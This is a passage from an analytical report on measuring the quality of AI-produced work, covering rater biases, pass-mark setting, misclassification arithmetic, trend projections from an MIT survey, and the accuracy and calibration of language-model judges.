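The MIT survey has each worker rate five answers to the same assignment. This saves reading time but can cause contrast effects, in which an answer seems better next to bad ones and worse next to good ones.

Suppose each score moves away from the average of the other four answers by 0.4 of the difference. An answer that deserves a 7 appears with answers that deserve an 8 and three 9s. Those four average 8.75, so its score falls by 0.7 to 6.3, and it fails. Another answer deserves a 6 and appears with two 3s and two 4s, which average 3.5. Its score rises by one point to 7, so it passes even though it is worse than the answer that failed.

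Random order prevents any model from always coming first or last, but it doesn't change which answers appear together. Whatever the order, a weak model's answers from 2023 would often appear beside stronger answers than a frontier model's would. In this example, contrast leaves the average of the five scores the same but makes the gaps between them 50% larger. An evaluation with strong contrast effects could therefore rank the models correctly but exaggerate the differences between them.

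Contrast between answers could also distort scores over time. If next year's survey drops the old models, a middling answer that used to be rated alongside weaker ones will look worse, and its score may fall even though the text is identical. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the scores the same answer receives alongside strong answers and alongside weak ones. They could also have some workers rate only one answer each, which costs more but rules out contrast within the survey. Those workers would still compare the answer with the work they see in their own jobs, which is closer to what a manager does.

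Another option is to show all raters the same example first. Nisbett and Wilson's students all watched an interview with a different, pleasant instructor before they saw the Belgian one, which gave both groups the same starting point. A survey could begin with an ordinary, usable answer that doesn't count toward the results.

### Raters who give everything the same score

The MIT survey's rule against nearly uniform scores removes honest workers as well as careless ones. Whether it makes the acceptance rate more accurate depends on how many there are of each.

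Suppose 100 workers rate five answers each. Eighty see answers of mixed quality and accept 55% of them. Twelve get an easy assignment that every model handled superbly, and they honestly give five 9s. The remaining eight give five 9s without reading anything.

| Ratings included | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 workers | 64% |
| Only the 92 who read the answers | 61% |
| Only the 80 with varied scores | 55% |

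The evaluator wants the middle figure but can't tell honest 9s from careless ones. In this example, excluding the uniform scores distorts the acceptance rate more than keeping the careless workers would have. If the honest uniform scores had all been low, the exclusion would have made the rate too high instead of too low.

The rule also becomes more harmful as models improve. It did little harm with the models of 2023 but could discard many of the best results of newer ones. In the MIT survey, 27% of answers scored 9. If scores were independent, a careful worker would give five 9s about once in 700 sets. If 70% of answers deserved a 9, the worker would do so in about 17% of sets. Scores for the same assignment are not independent, because an easy task tends to produce several good answers. Honest uniform scores are therefore probably more common than these figures suggest.

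Evaluators could check whether workers who give uniform ratings have read the answers by planting an obviously bad answer in each set. A worker who gives the planted answer a 2 and the other five a 9 has read them, while one who gives all six a 9 probably hasn't. The planted answer might make the others look better by contrast, so it should come last. For data already collected, evaluators can report the acceptance rate with and without the workers who gave uniform ratings but passed the other quality checks.

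### Teaching people what not to do

Companies have long tried to train supervisors to avoid these errors. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) sorts the research into four kinds of training. Error training warns raters about halo and leniency. Dimension training explains the qualities they will rate, observation training teaches them to notice and record what people do, and frame-of-reference training gives them a shared standard.

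Training raters to avoid halo and leniency errors can make their ratings look better but less accurate. Raters learn that high scores are lenient and that similar scores are a sign of halo, so they give lower and more varied scores. According to Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, this replaces one rating habit with another and does not improve accuracy. Stamoulis cites a 1980 study by Bernardin and Pence, which found that such training could reduce accuracy.

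Warning raters about halo can make their ratings less accurate. Suppose a memo deserves an 8 each for accuracy, clarity and advice. A rater who has just heard a warning about halo might give it an 8, a 6 and a 7. These scores vary more and are lower on average, which would have counted as an improvement in older studies, but two of the three are wrong. The National Research Council also warns against telling raters to avoid similar or high ratings, which may be accurate.

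The National Research Council describes a four-hour workshop, tested by Fay and Latham in 1982, that concentrated on accurate observation and didn't prescribe how scores should be spread. Trainees rated behavior on videotape, discussed their mistakes and worked out how to avoid them. Rating errors were one and a half to three times as large among people who hadn't attended. Most results for rater training were less impressive. A 1986 review of 15 studies, mainly in laboratories, found small to moderate effects on halo and leniency.

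### Teaching a shared standard

In frame-of-reference training, the trainer defines each quality and describes work at different levels. Trainees score a practice example and compare their scores. The trainer then gives the score the example should have received and explains why. In experiments, the session takes about 45 minutes.

Training can address halo with a specific practice example instead of a general warning. For budget memos, the example might explain an overspend well but get the total wrong. A trainee who gives it a 7 for accuracy because the explanation is convincing would learn that a wrong total deserves no more than a 3, though the memo can still score high for clarity.

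In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) analyzed more than four times as many studies as Woehr and Huffcutt and found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. It helped most with recognizing what people had done and with differential accuracy, which is the correlation, for each quality, between a rater's scores for several people and the correct scores.

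Differential accuracy is measured here by a correlation, which does not depend on how high or low the ratings are overall. An improvement in it therefore helps in comparing models but gives little evidence of whether an acceptance rate of 60% is right.

Other experiments suggest that training affects how high raters' scores are. In four of them, a total of 471 students rated the same two videos, one of a manager doing well and one of a manager doing badly. Students with frame-of-reference training and those with only general instruction gave the good manager similar scores, but those with only general instruction scored the bad manager higher on five of six ratings. The difference between good and bad performance explained 54.6% of the variation in scores in the group with frame-of-reference training and 33.5% in the other.

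If people rate AI work in the same way, an untrained panel would tend to accept too much bad work. Two videos are a narrow basis for that conclusion, since the managers may also have differed in age or looks. Only the trained students had practiced on a third video, which could explain some of the benefit. When researchers tested the parts of the training separately, practice improved accuracy, especially with feedback. Teaching raters the standard made them agree more but didn't make them more accurate than practice did.

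Training may also add little for people who already know the work. In *The effect of rater training*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect, although a study this small could easily miss a modest one. Davis found that even before they were trained or saw the rubric, raters of language tests were about as consistent as those who score real tests. However, they had received some example responses, which may have been enough to make them consistent.

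Showing raters examples takes much less time and preparation than giving them a course. A 45-minute session for the 9,171 workers in the data that Lyu and Thompson analyzed would have taken nearly 6,900 hours in total and required practice material for at least 680 occupations. Two or three scored examples of everyday writing would take each worker a few minutes and could at least show what counts as needing no edits. An evaluator could give the examples to a randomly chosen half of the workers and compare the two groups' acceptance rates.

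Even with training, someone has to decide which scores are correct. Training experiments usually treat the agreed scores of a few experienced judges as the truth, so "accuracy" means agreement with those judges. If the judges are more demanding than most managers, training will make the raters too demanding as well, and their high agreement will hide the error. Training is most useful when there is one standard to teach, such as the terms of a particular client's order. If the aim is to learn how often different managers would accept a memo, teaching all the raters a single standard removes some of the differences the evaluator set out to measure.

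### Rating one quality at a time

Another possible remedy for halo is to rate all the memos for accuracy, then all of them for clarity. With human raters, this seems to make no difference. A 1983 review by Landy and Farr, cited by the National Research Council, found that supervisors gave identical ratings whether they rated one employee at a time or one quality at a time.

A likely reason is that the supervisors already had an overall opinion of each employee, and changing the order of the questions couldn't remove it. Someone who has read a whole memo also has an overall opinion of it. Having different people rate different qualities should work better. One rater can check the figures against the source files without seeing the finished layout, while another judges the presentation. Each task is also quicker, which offsets part of the cost of a second rater. Language models, which evaluators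 also use as judges, can start afresh for each criterion, so the evidence on supervisors may not apply to them.

### Knowing who did the work

Raters' opinions of an author can affect their opinion of the work, as the marks for Landy and Sigall's essay showed. Ordinary performance ratings are a poor guide to the size of this effect, because the people rated may really perform differently. In 74 studies that the National Research Council describes, white raters scored the average white employee above 64% of Black employees, and Black raters scored the average Black employee above 67% of white employees. Both figures would be 50% if race had no effect. A later analysis found differences of almost the same size in measures such as units produced and customer complaints, so rater bias can't be the whole explanation. Experiments that attach different names to the same work avoid this problem.

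GDPval showed its experts unlabeled work but acknowledges that habits of style may have made some models recognizable. An evaluator can ask experts after each comparison which deliverable they think came from AI. The blinding worked if they are right about half the time. If they are usually right, the result is harder to interpret, since experts may have recognized the style or simply assumed that the worse work was the machine's. Asking for the guess before the verdict would only partly separate these possibilities, and it would draw experts' attention to who made the work, which blinding is supposed to keep out of mind.

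Rewriting all the deliverables in one house style would hide more clues to their authorship, but it would also remove real differences in writing and layout that clients pay for. A reasonable compromise is to standardize only features that don't affect quality, such as file names, fonts and references to the author.

Neither GDPval nor the MIT survey tells raters which work is AI's, so their results don't show how an AI label changes a verdict. The survey could test this without deceiving anyone by telling a random half of the workers that AI wrote the answers and telling the other half nothing. The uninformed half's acceptance rate would be the better measure of the text's quality, while the informed half's might better predict acceptance in an office where people know that a colleague used AI. A manager there might check the figures more carefully and find real mistakes, or might reject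 a sound memo out of distrust, so the evaluator would also need to ask raters for their reasons and check them against the memo.

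## Where the line for acceptable work is drawn

The MIT survey's headline figure counts answers that score at least 7 out of 9. Mertens and colleagues also report results for stricter lines. Of all answers, 60.0% reach 7 (minimally sufficient), 49.7% reach 8 (as good as an average worker's) and 27.0% reach 9 (superior). At least 90% reach 4, which means the work is useful after major edits. Someone could therefore use the same ratings to report that AI does useful work nine times out of ten, or that it does superior work about a quarter of the time.

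### What a yes or no leaves out

A pass/fail verdict doesn't show how far the work was from the line. Suppose the line is 7, and a model's budget memos improve from 3, which means substantial rework, to 6, which means minor edits. Its users save a lot of time, but its acceptance rate stays at zero. If the memos improve by one more point, the rate rises to 100%. Mertens and colleagues cite research suggesting that pass/fail scoring may partly explain some apparently sudden jumps in AI ability.

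Many scores also fall near the line at 7, which is almost exactly the average (the mean is 6.92 and the standard deviation is 1.94). That is why being one point stricter would cut the acceptance rate by ten percentage points. In the full wording of the scale, which Lyu and Thompson reproduce, the line separates work that needs "minor edits" from work that needs none. A rater's verdict on a good memo with no date may therefore depend on whether the rater counts adding a date as an edit.

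### How test designers set a pass mark

Exam designers have the same problem and have developed formal procedures for it, called standard setting. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, stress that every procedure relies on judgement and that there is no "true" pass mark that a perfect panel could discover. In the process they describe, policymakers first state what decisions the pass mark will serve, and educators describe what someone at each level can do. A panel of 10 to 15 judges then turns these descriptions into a provisional pass mark. The policymakers can adjust it, for example if they think failing a deserving student is worse than passing an undeserving one. After the first round of testing, they check whether the results make sense.

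One of the best-known ways for a panel to choose the score is the Angoff method, which dates from 1971. Questionmark (2013), an assessment company, divides it into five steps:

1. Select the judges.
2. Have them take the test, so that they know how hard it is.
3. Have each judge picture a candidate who is only just good enough, and estimate the chance that this candidate would get each question right.
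4. Review the estimates together, and let judges change theirs.
5. Add up each judge's estimates and average the totals. The result is the pass mark.

The method can set a line for a deliverable if the deliverable has a rubric. The criteria take the place of the questions, and the judges picture a barely acceptable piece of work. Here are invented estimates from three finance managers for a budget memo:

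| Criterion | Manager A | Manager B | Manager C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct overspend | 100% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Separates fares from trips | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Says which costs will recur | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Recommends a course of action | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Has a date | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Expected number of criteria met | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 3.50 |

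The pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, but no memo can score 3.5, so someone has to decide whether a memo must meet three criteria or four to pass. Even with a pass mark of four, a memo that gets only the overspend wrong would pass, so the panel would still need a separate rule for that mistake.

The managers also have to imagine a borderline memo and express what they imagine in percentages, which is hard. *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006) critically reviews the method and its assumptions but still recommends how to use it.

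An overall score from 1 to 9 has no separate items, so the Angoff method doesn't fit it. A panel can judge whole pieces of work instead. Suppose managers read several hundred answers from the MIT survey without seeing the scores, and say which ones they would use as they are. They would use 35% of the answers that workers scored 6, 65% of those scored 7 and 85% of those scored 8. If wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the line belongs at 7, the lowest score at which an answer is more likely than not to be usable. If the two mistakes have different costs, the rule is to accept an answer when

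chance that it is usable > cost of a wrong acceptance / (cost of a wrong acceptance + cost of a wrong rejection)

If using a bad contract is four times as bad as needlessly redoing a good one, the chance that the contract is good has to be above 80%, and the line for acceptable work moves up to 8. A restaurant could reasonably keep the line at 7. Zieky and Perie similarly point out that a university may need a higher pass mark in English for foreign students studying English than for those studying mathematics.

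In the MIT survey, each worker decides alone what "minimally sufficient" means. Instead, a separate panel of 13 people could set the line for each of the 22 job families. That would take 286 people, far fewer than the thousands of workers who rated the answers.

### A line based on doctors' own answers

Another approach is to give professionals the same tasks and base the line on how well they do. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded them. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the line is 10.

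The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers fell short of a line based on their own work. Zheng and colleagues compare their approach to established methods that use groups of test takers. One of these, the borderline-group method, uses the typical score of people whom judges consider barely good enough. The average of ordinary professionals is a more demanding line, unless many of them are barely good enough. Zheng and colleagues don't present their line as a standard of clinical safety.

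In the main score used by Zheng and colleagues, an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets zero. Above that, the score rises evenly from 1/21 for 10 criteria to full marks for 30. GPT-5.2, the best of 11 models, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9%. The formula alone can produce a gap of this size. If every answer met 52.1% of its criteria, all of them would be well above the 10-criterion line, but the score would still be only about 32%. Zheng and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that many answers pick up scattered points without reaching the line, but a direct count is better evidence. Of the 27,500 answers from all the models, 2,608 (9.5%) met 8 or 9 criteria and got no credit.

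The graders also differed. Physicians graded the answers that set the line, but GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers for the main results. On a set of answers that both had graded, GPT-5.1 counted 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians counted 51.0% and 54.3%. Because GPT-5.1 was stricter, the models needed better answers than the physicians did to reach the same line of 10.

### Verdicts close to the line

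Psychologists distinguish the accuracy of a pass-or-fail verdict from its consistency. Classification accuracy is how often the verdict matches the one the work's true score would give, and classification consistency is how often two independent scorings give the same verdict. Both are lowest for work near the passing line.

Suppose raters' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and raters round to the nearest whole score. With the line at 7, the results are:

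| True score | Chance of passing | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 7% | 88% |
| 6 | 31% | 31% | 57% |
| 7 | 69% | 31% | 57% |
| 8 | 93% | 7% | 88% |
| 9 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

If the errors in the MIT survey were this large, the reliability of its scores would be about 0.73, which is higher than the usual estimates for a single supervisor's ratings. Even so, nearly a third of the verdicts on work that deserves a 6 or a 7 would be wrong.

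An experiment with an automated judge shows the same pattern. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short science answers, each known to contain certain items from a ten-item checklist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answers, producing 180 usable results. It was wrong about 4.7% of individual items, but its pass-or-fail verdicts were wrong 3.9% of the time with a pass mark of 4 items and 10.0% of the time with a pass mark of 6. The answers contained about 5.5 items on average, so many were close to the higher pass mark. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of missing items and overlooked only 0.1% of those present, so it passed too many answers.

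Zhu could count the wrong verdicts because the right ones were known. Test designers often don't know the right verdicts, so they estimate accuracy from a single set of scores, using a method by Livingston and Lewis. With a pass mark of 5, the method put the judge's accuracy at 0.81, but the actual accuracy was 0.93. Even when every verdict was correct, the method's estimate was only 0.78. The method estimates whether an answer would get the same verdict with a different selection of checklist items. That is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong. To measure that, an evaluator needs some work whose quality is already known.

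### The arithmetic of mistaken verdicts

Call a piece of work sound if it would survive a thorough check by someone who knows the job. Raters pass some of the sound work and, by mistake, some of the unsound work:

observed acceptance rate = (share of sound work × chance it passes) + (share of unsound work × chance it passes)

Suppose raters accept 90% of sound answers, 40% of unsound answers, and 60% of answers overall. Then only 40% of the answers are sound. Out of 100 answers, the raters accept 36 of the 40 sound ones and 24 of the 60 unsound ones, so two in five of the answers they accept are unsound.

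The 90% and 40% are invented, and nobody has measured these rates for the MIT survey. Other rates give very different results for the same 60%:

| Sound work that passes | Unsound work that passes | Share of work that is sound | How often two raters would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 62.5% | 82% |
| 90% | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| 70% | 10% | 83% | 62% |

The last column assumes that the two raters make their mistakes independently. The acceptance rate is 20 points too high in the second row and 23 points too low in the third, yet the raters agree about equally often in both. Rating every answer twice would therefore show that verdicts were unreliable, but it might not show whether the 60% was too high or too low.

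Experts could settle the question by recalculating every figure and looking up every reference in a few hundred answers. The evaluator could then count how many sound and unsound answers ordinary raters had accepted. If raters had accepted 40% of 150 unsound answers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points.

If managers miss the same mistakes as the raters, 60% could be the right answer to the survey's question about managers but much too high an estimate of how much of the work is sound.

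### Short tasks and long tasks

Mistaken verdicts also affect comparisons between tasks. Mertens and colleagues base their main conclusion on the finding that acceptance falls only slowly as tasks get longer. If success fell steeply with length, each new generation of models would suddenly master a range of tasks that earlier models could not do, which they call a crashing wave. A flat relation means that models improve gradually on short and long tasks alike, like a rising tide.

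They measure the relation in log-odds. The odds of acceptance are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The fitted curve for all 41 models is

log-odds of acceptance = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length in minutes)

With a slope of −0.27, an acceptance rate of 60% falls to about 53% when a task takes a person ten times as long. In data from METR, a research group that tests AI on software and research tasks, the slope is −1.08, which would lower a success rate of 60% to about 34%.

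Mistakes by raters make a slope look flatter. A wrong verdict on sound work is always a rejection, and a wrong verdict on unsound work is always an acceptance, so mistakes lower high success rates and raise low ones. If the chances of passing are the same for short and long tasks,

observed difference = true difference × (chance that sound work passes − chance that unsound work passes)

If raters accept 90% of sound work and 40% of unsound work, the difference they observe between short and long tasks is half the true one. For example, if 60% of the work on short tasks and 20% of the work on long tasks is sound, raters accept 70% of the short-task work and 50% of the long-task work. The observed difference is 20 percentage points, while the true difference is 40.

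These numbers are close to the survey's. Its curve gives an acceptance rate of about 70% for a five-minute task and 53% for a 40-hour one. If raters pass 90% of sound work and 40% of unsound work, then about 59% of the work on five-minute tasks is sound, compared with 25% on 40-hour tasks, and the slope between those two lengths is about −0.54. That is twice as steep as the survey's slope but half as steep as METR's. To match METR's slope, raters would have to pass about 51% of unsound work, in which case less than a quarter of all answers would be sound.

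Mertens and colleagues tested whether errors in the workers' estimates of task length could explain why their slope is flatter than METR's. They started with METR's slope and added random errors to the task lengths until it was as flat as their own. The typical estimate had to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. This is a good reply about task lengths, but it doesn't cover wrong verdicts. They accept that judging only the final output may add noise, but say it is unlikely to bias their estimates materially. That would be reasonable for numerical scores whose errors average out to zero, but mistakes in yes-or-no verdicts flatten the slope even when they are random.

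Mertens and colleagues give more weight to the nature of the tasks. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug in a program, while much of the work in the survey is open-ended. In the model they use to interpret their curve, a task is a chain of critical steps, and one fatal mistake ruins the result. The slope is steep if longer tasks have much longer chains. A bug in one step can stop a whole program from working, but a plan for a nine-month leadership program can have a weak section and still be usable. They also tested whether METR's slope was steep only because its data include very short tasks. Without those tasks, the slope was still −0.99.

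Subject matter alone doesn't explain the gap, since the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in the survey is −0.29. But those tasks asked for a page of text rather than a working program, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation. The two explanations may also overlap, because open-ended work has no answer key and raters are probably more likely to misjudge it.

Mistaken verdicts could account for a good part of the difference between the slopes, but the arithmetic can't establish that they do, because the true error rates are unknown and may change with task length. Suppose raters accept 90% of sound work at any length, but pass 30% of unsound work on short tasks and 50% on long ones. If 60% of the short work and 30% of the long work is sound, they accept 66% and 62%, so a difference of 30 points shrinks to four. Raters could also be harsher on long tasks, because one page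 looks thin for a week's work. In that case, the true relation could be even flatter than the survey's. Experts would need to check answers to both short and long tasks to find out.

### The trend and the projections to 2030

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues used only each quarter's frontier models, from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the acceptance rate at the line of 7 rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Each later year of release multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.5. Extending the trend gives a projection for 2030, which depends on where the line is:

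| Line | Acceptance rate, all 41 models | Slope | Time for the failure rate to halve | Time for feasible task length to double | Projected success rate in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | 60.0% | −0.27 | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months | 88–97% |
| 8 or higher | 49.7% | −0.26 | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months | 85–96% |
| 9 | 27.0% | −0.21 | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months | 78–91% |

The ranges cover tasks of different lengths. "Feasible task length" is the length of task that models complete at a given success rate.

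At the stricter lines, failure rates halve more slowly but feasible task length doubles more quickly, so whether progress is faster or slower there depends on the measure. When success rates barely change with task length, a small rise in success at every length means that models reach a given success rate on much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

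They describe the projections as an upper bound because the projections assume that progress continues at the same pace, while growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow down. The projection for a score of 9 goes furthest beyond the data. It also assumes that the standard stays the same, but scores of 8 and 9 are defined by what an average worker produces. If AI helps workers do better work by 2030, an answer that gets a 9 today might get only an 8.

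The projection has been fairly stable between versions of the study. Bove (2026) reports in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* that the preliminary version projected success rates of 80% to 95% at the line of 7 by 2029. Another year at the current trend would raise those rates to about 86% to 97%, almost the same as the later projection for 2030.

Raters' mistakes could make the trend look slower or faster than it is. If raters always pass 90% of sound work and 40% of unsound work, a rise in acceptance from 60% to 70% means the share of sound work rose from 40% to 60%, twice the observed gain. Acceptance could also never exceed 90% at those rates, so the upper part of the projected range would be impossible. But if newer models' unsound work is more convincing, and raters now pass 57% of it instead of 40%, acceptance would rise from 60% to 70% even if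 the share of sound work stayed at 40%.

Evaluators can already test part of the projection. For 90-minute tasks, the fitted trend implies an acceptance rate of about 81% for frontier models released at the end of 2026. Workers could rate answers from those models mixed with some answers from the first survey, whose new ratings would show whether raters had become stricter or more lenient. Experts could then thoroughly check a few hundred of the old and new answers to see whether the share of sound work had also risen.

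## Language models as judges of work

Evaluators use language models as judges mainly because human judges are slow and expensive. The expert comparisons for a single AI model in *GDPval* take about a year of one person's working time. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) collected 110,571 responses from automated judges of student essays for about $460, less than half a cent each.

Cheap scores are useful only if they measure what people think they measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have adopted automated judges faster than they have tested them. Researchers usually test a judge by checking whether its scores correlate with people's, but people and judges are often asked to score in different ways. For one popular collection of news summaries, people compared five summaries at once on a five-point scale. Later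 studies had automated judges score the summaries one by one, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100.

### How evaluators set up a judge

An automated judge can score each answer separately. The score then doesn't depend on the other answers in the set, which suits an evaluator who wants an acceptance rate.

A judge can also read several answers to the same assignment together and rank or score them. This makes it easier to see which answer is better, but it can cause the same contrast effects that occur when a worker rates five answers in a row.

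In the remaining method, the judge checks the work against each criterion in a rubric, either all in one request or each in a separate request.

Lyu and Thompson tested the first two methods on answers from the MIT survey. To score a single answer, the model received an occupation, a length of experience, the assignment and an answer presented as a colleague's. It then filled in the workers' questionnaire, including the nine-point scale for how a manager would view the answer. To score several answers together, it read all the answers to an assignment, usually five, and gave only the manager ratings. Some prompts also included a worker's ratings of answers to another task, usually from the same occupation.

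### Thirty-three judges and 4,501 ratings

Lyu and Thompson's audit, from October 2026, compares 33 judge configurations (combinations of a model, a prompt and settings) with 4,501 worker ratings. The models include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, but none of the strongest models of late 2026. More than half of the configurations use Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, alone or with other models, so the 33 tests are not independent.

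The audit first measures whether judges rank answers in the same order as workers. For each pair of answers to the same assignment that a worker scored differently, a judge gets 1 for the same order, 0 for the opposite order and 0.5 for a tie. The average is the judge's pair accuracy, and guessing would give 0.5. All 33 configurations beat chance, with a median of 0.631 and a high of 0.658.

A much simpler program scored 0.643. It predicts a rating from the words in an answer and how often each appears, with extra weight on words that few answers contain. It isn't given the assignment, so it can't assess whether an answer addresses the task. The program was trained on 36,649 worker ratings, an advantage most of the judges lacked, and it may have partly identified which AI model wrote an answer from its vocabulary. Even so, a judge that reads the assignment should clearly beat it.

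These accuracies are hard to interpret because each answer has only one worker's rating. If two workers would rank only 70% of pairs the same way, 0.658 would be close to the best any judge could do.

The judges differed far more in how many answers they accepted. Workers gave 61.1% of the answers a score of 7 or higher. On the same answers, the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, with a median of 43.9%.

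| Judge | Pair accuracy | Average difference from workers' scores | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one answer at a time | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Word-frequency program | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| Qwen trained on worker ratings, several answers together | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one answer at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Qwen trained on worker ratings, one answer at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
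| Llama-3.3-70B, one answer at a time | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |

Twenty-nine of the 33 judges gave lower scores on average than the workers did, and the median difference was 1.18 points. In a separate run on all 45,796 ratings in the data, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave a 9 to fewer than 0.05% of answers, while workers gave a 9 to 27%.

Training Qwen on the workers' ratings made it too lenient when it scored one answer at a time, possibly because it always returned the score it gave the highest probability. Nearly half of the workers' ratings were 8s and 9s, so one of those may be the most likely score for almost every answer, even though workers rejected almost 40% of the answers.

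### Same order, opposite verdicts

Pair accuracy can't detect differences in strictness. Suppose a worker and a judge score five budget memos, and the acceptance threshold is 7:

| Memo | Worker's score | Judge's score | Worker's verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | Accept | Reject |
| B | 7 | 4 | Accept | Reject |
| C | 8 | 5 | Accept | Reject |
| D | 8 | 5 | Accept | Reject |
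| E | 9 | 6 | Accept | Reject |

The judge has perfect pair accuracy, and its scores correlate perfectly with the worker's. Yet the worker accepts every answer and the judge rejects them all. The judge is three points stricter than the worker, slightly less than the average gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the workers in the audit. Given their acceptance rates, Opus and the workers must have reached opposite verdicts on at least 58% of the answers.

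Pair accuracy was also a poor predictor of how strictly the real judges scored. Opus and the trained version of Qwen that scored one answer at a time had almost the same pair accuracy, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart on a nine-point scale.

A judge can also come close to the workers' average score but accept a different share of the work. GPT-OSS-120B's average was within 0.12 points of the workers', but its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points too high because its scores were less spread out. For example, if a worker gives three memos a 5, a 7 and a 9, and a judge gives all of them a 7, both average 7, but the worker accepts two memos and the judge accepts all three.

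An evaluator who wants an acceptance rate should therefore choose a judge by how closely it reproduces workers' acceptance rates. Lyu and Thompson tested this by repeatedly splitting the tasks in half, choosing a judge on one half and checking it on the other. Judges chosen for pair accuracy missed the workers' acceptance rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for judges chosen for matching that rate. The pair accuracy of the second group was only 0.018 lower.

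The errors carry over into conclusions about occupations. Workers accepted most of the sampled answers in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while Opus did so in only one. GPT-OSS-120B came much closer to the workers overall but disagreed with their majority in 30.9% of occupations. Calling every occupation acceptable would have produced almost the same disagreement, 31.3%. The workers' averages for each occupation are unreliable, so even a good judge would disagree with them in some cases.

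Showing the judge several answers together improved its ordering but could make comparisons between occupations worse. When the trained Qwen model used this format, with examples, its pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658, but the correlation between its average scores for each occupation and the workers' average scores fell from 0.254 to 0.087. Its scores had become more like rankings within each set. If a judge gives the best of five answers an 8 whether the set is good or bad, its scores are little help in identifying which assignments AI does well. Lyu and Thompson found the same pattern with new tasks and workers, using criteria they had fixed in advance. The format also improved ordering in the other four models they compared, but only the trained Qwen model and an earlier version of it showed a clear decline at the occupation level.

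### What calibration can repair

An evaluator can correct a judge that is consistently too strict by having people rate some of the answers, working out which human rating usually goes with each of the judge's scores, and converting the judge's remaining scores accordingly. Lyu and Thompson used a version that preserves the judge's ranking of the answers, apart from ties. It brought the average score of every judge with nearly complete results to within 0.003 points of the workers' average.

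The calibrated scores still predicted individual workers' ratings poorly. The best judge's scores explained 8.5% of the variation. The standard deviation was 1.94 points for the workers' ratings and 1.85 for the errors in predicting them, so knowing the judge's score barely helped. Calibration can change how high the scores are and how far apart, but it can't add information missing from the judge's scores, so a sound memo and a misleading one with the same score before calibration will have the same score after it.

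Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from error in the workers' ratings. If half of the variation in their ratings were error, a judge that explained 8.5% of the total variation would explain about 17% of the real differences in quality. That would still be a weak basis for deciding whether to use a particular memo.

Calibrating a judge's scores to workers' average ratings can give the wrong acceptance rate. Suppose a strict judge gives half of the answers a 4 and half a 6. Workers' ratings average 6.8 for the first half and 7.4 for the second, so calibration replaces the 4s with 6.8 and the 6s with 7.4. At a threshold of 7, only the second half passes, so the acceptance rate is 50%. But workers may have accepted 55% of the first half and 67% of the second, or 61% overall. In the audit, the median error in the acceptance rate after this kind of calibration was 10.7 percentage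 points.

Converting each score directly into a chance of acceptance, such as 55% for a 4 and 67% for a 6, works better. It reduced the error in the overall rate to at most 0.1 points. However, an evaluator could get an equally accurate overall rate by ignoring the judge and giving every answer the acceptance rate of the human-rated sample. An accurate overall rate after calibration is therefore no evidence that a judge can tell good work from bad.

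### Why the judges saved little human work

Even a mediocre judge could in principle reduce the number of human ratings an evaluation needs. The judge scores every answer, people rate a random sample, and the evaluator combines the results:

estimated average = judge's average on all answers + average of (worker's score − judge's score) in the sample

The last term corrects for the judge's strictness. The method helps only if the judge's scores rise and fall with the workers' scores. Otherwise, the judge adds noise, which the sample then has to correct. An evaluator can limit this noise by giving a weak judge less weight.

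With the best weight, a judge that explains 8.5% of the variation can reduce the standard error by at most

1 − √(1 − 0.085) = 4.3%

At that limit, about 915 human ratings combined with the judge's scores would be as precise as 1,000 human ratings alone. In Lyu and Thompson's simulations, the change in the spread of the estimates ranged from a 4% decrease to a 2% increase. Calibrating the judge on the same small sample brought no consistent improvement and widened the margins of error.

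A better judge would further reduce the number of human labels needed. But Lyu and Thompson cite a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge can at most halve this number if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit matters most for new frontier models, because a more accurate model may not exist to judge them.

### Are the workers too lenient?

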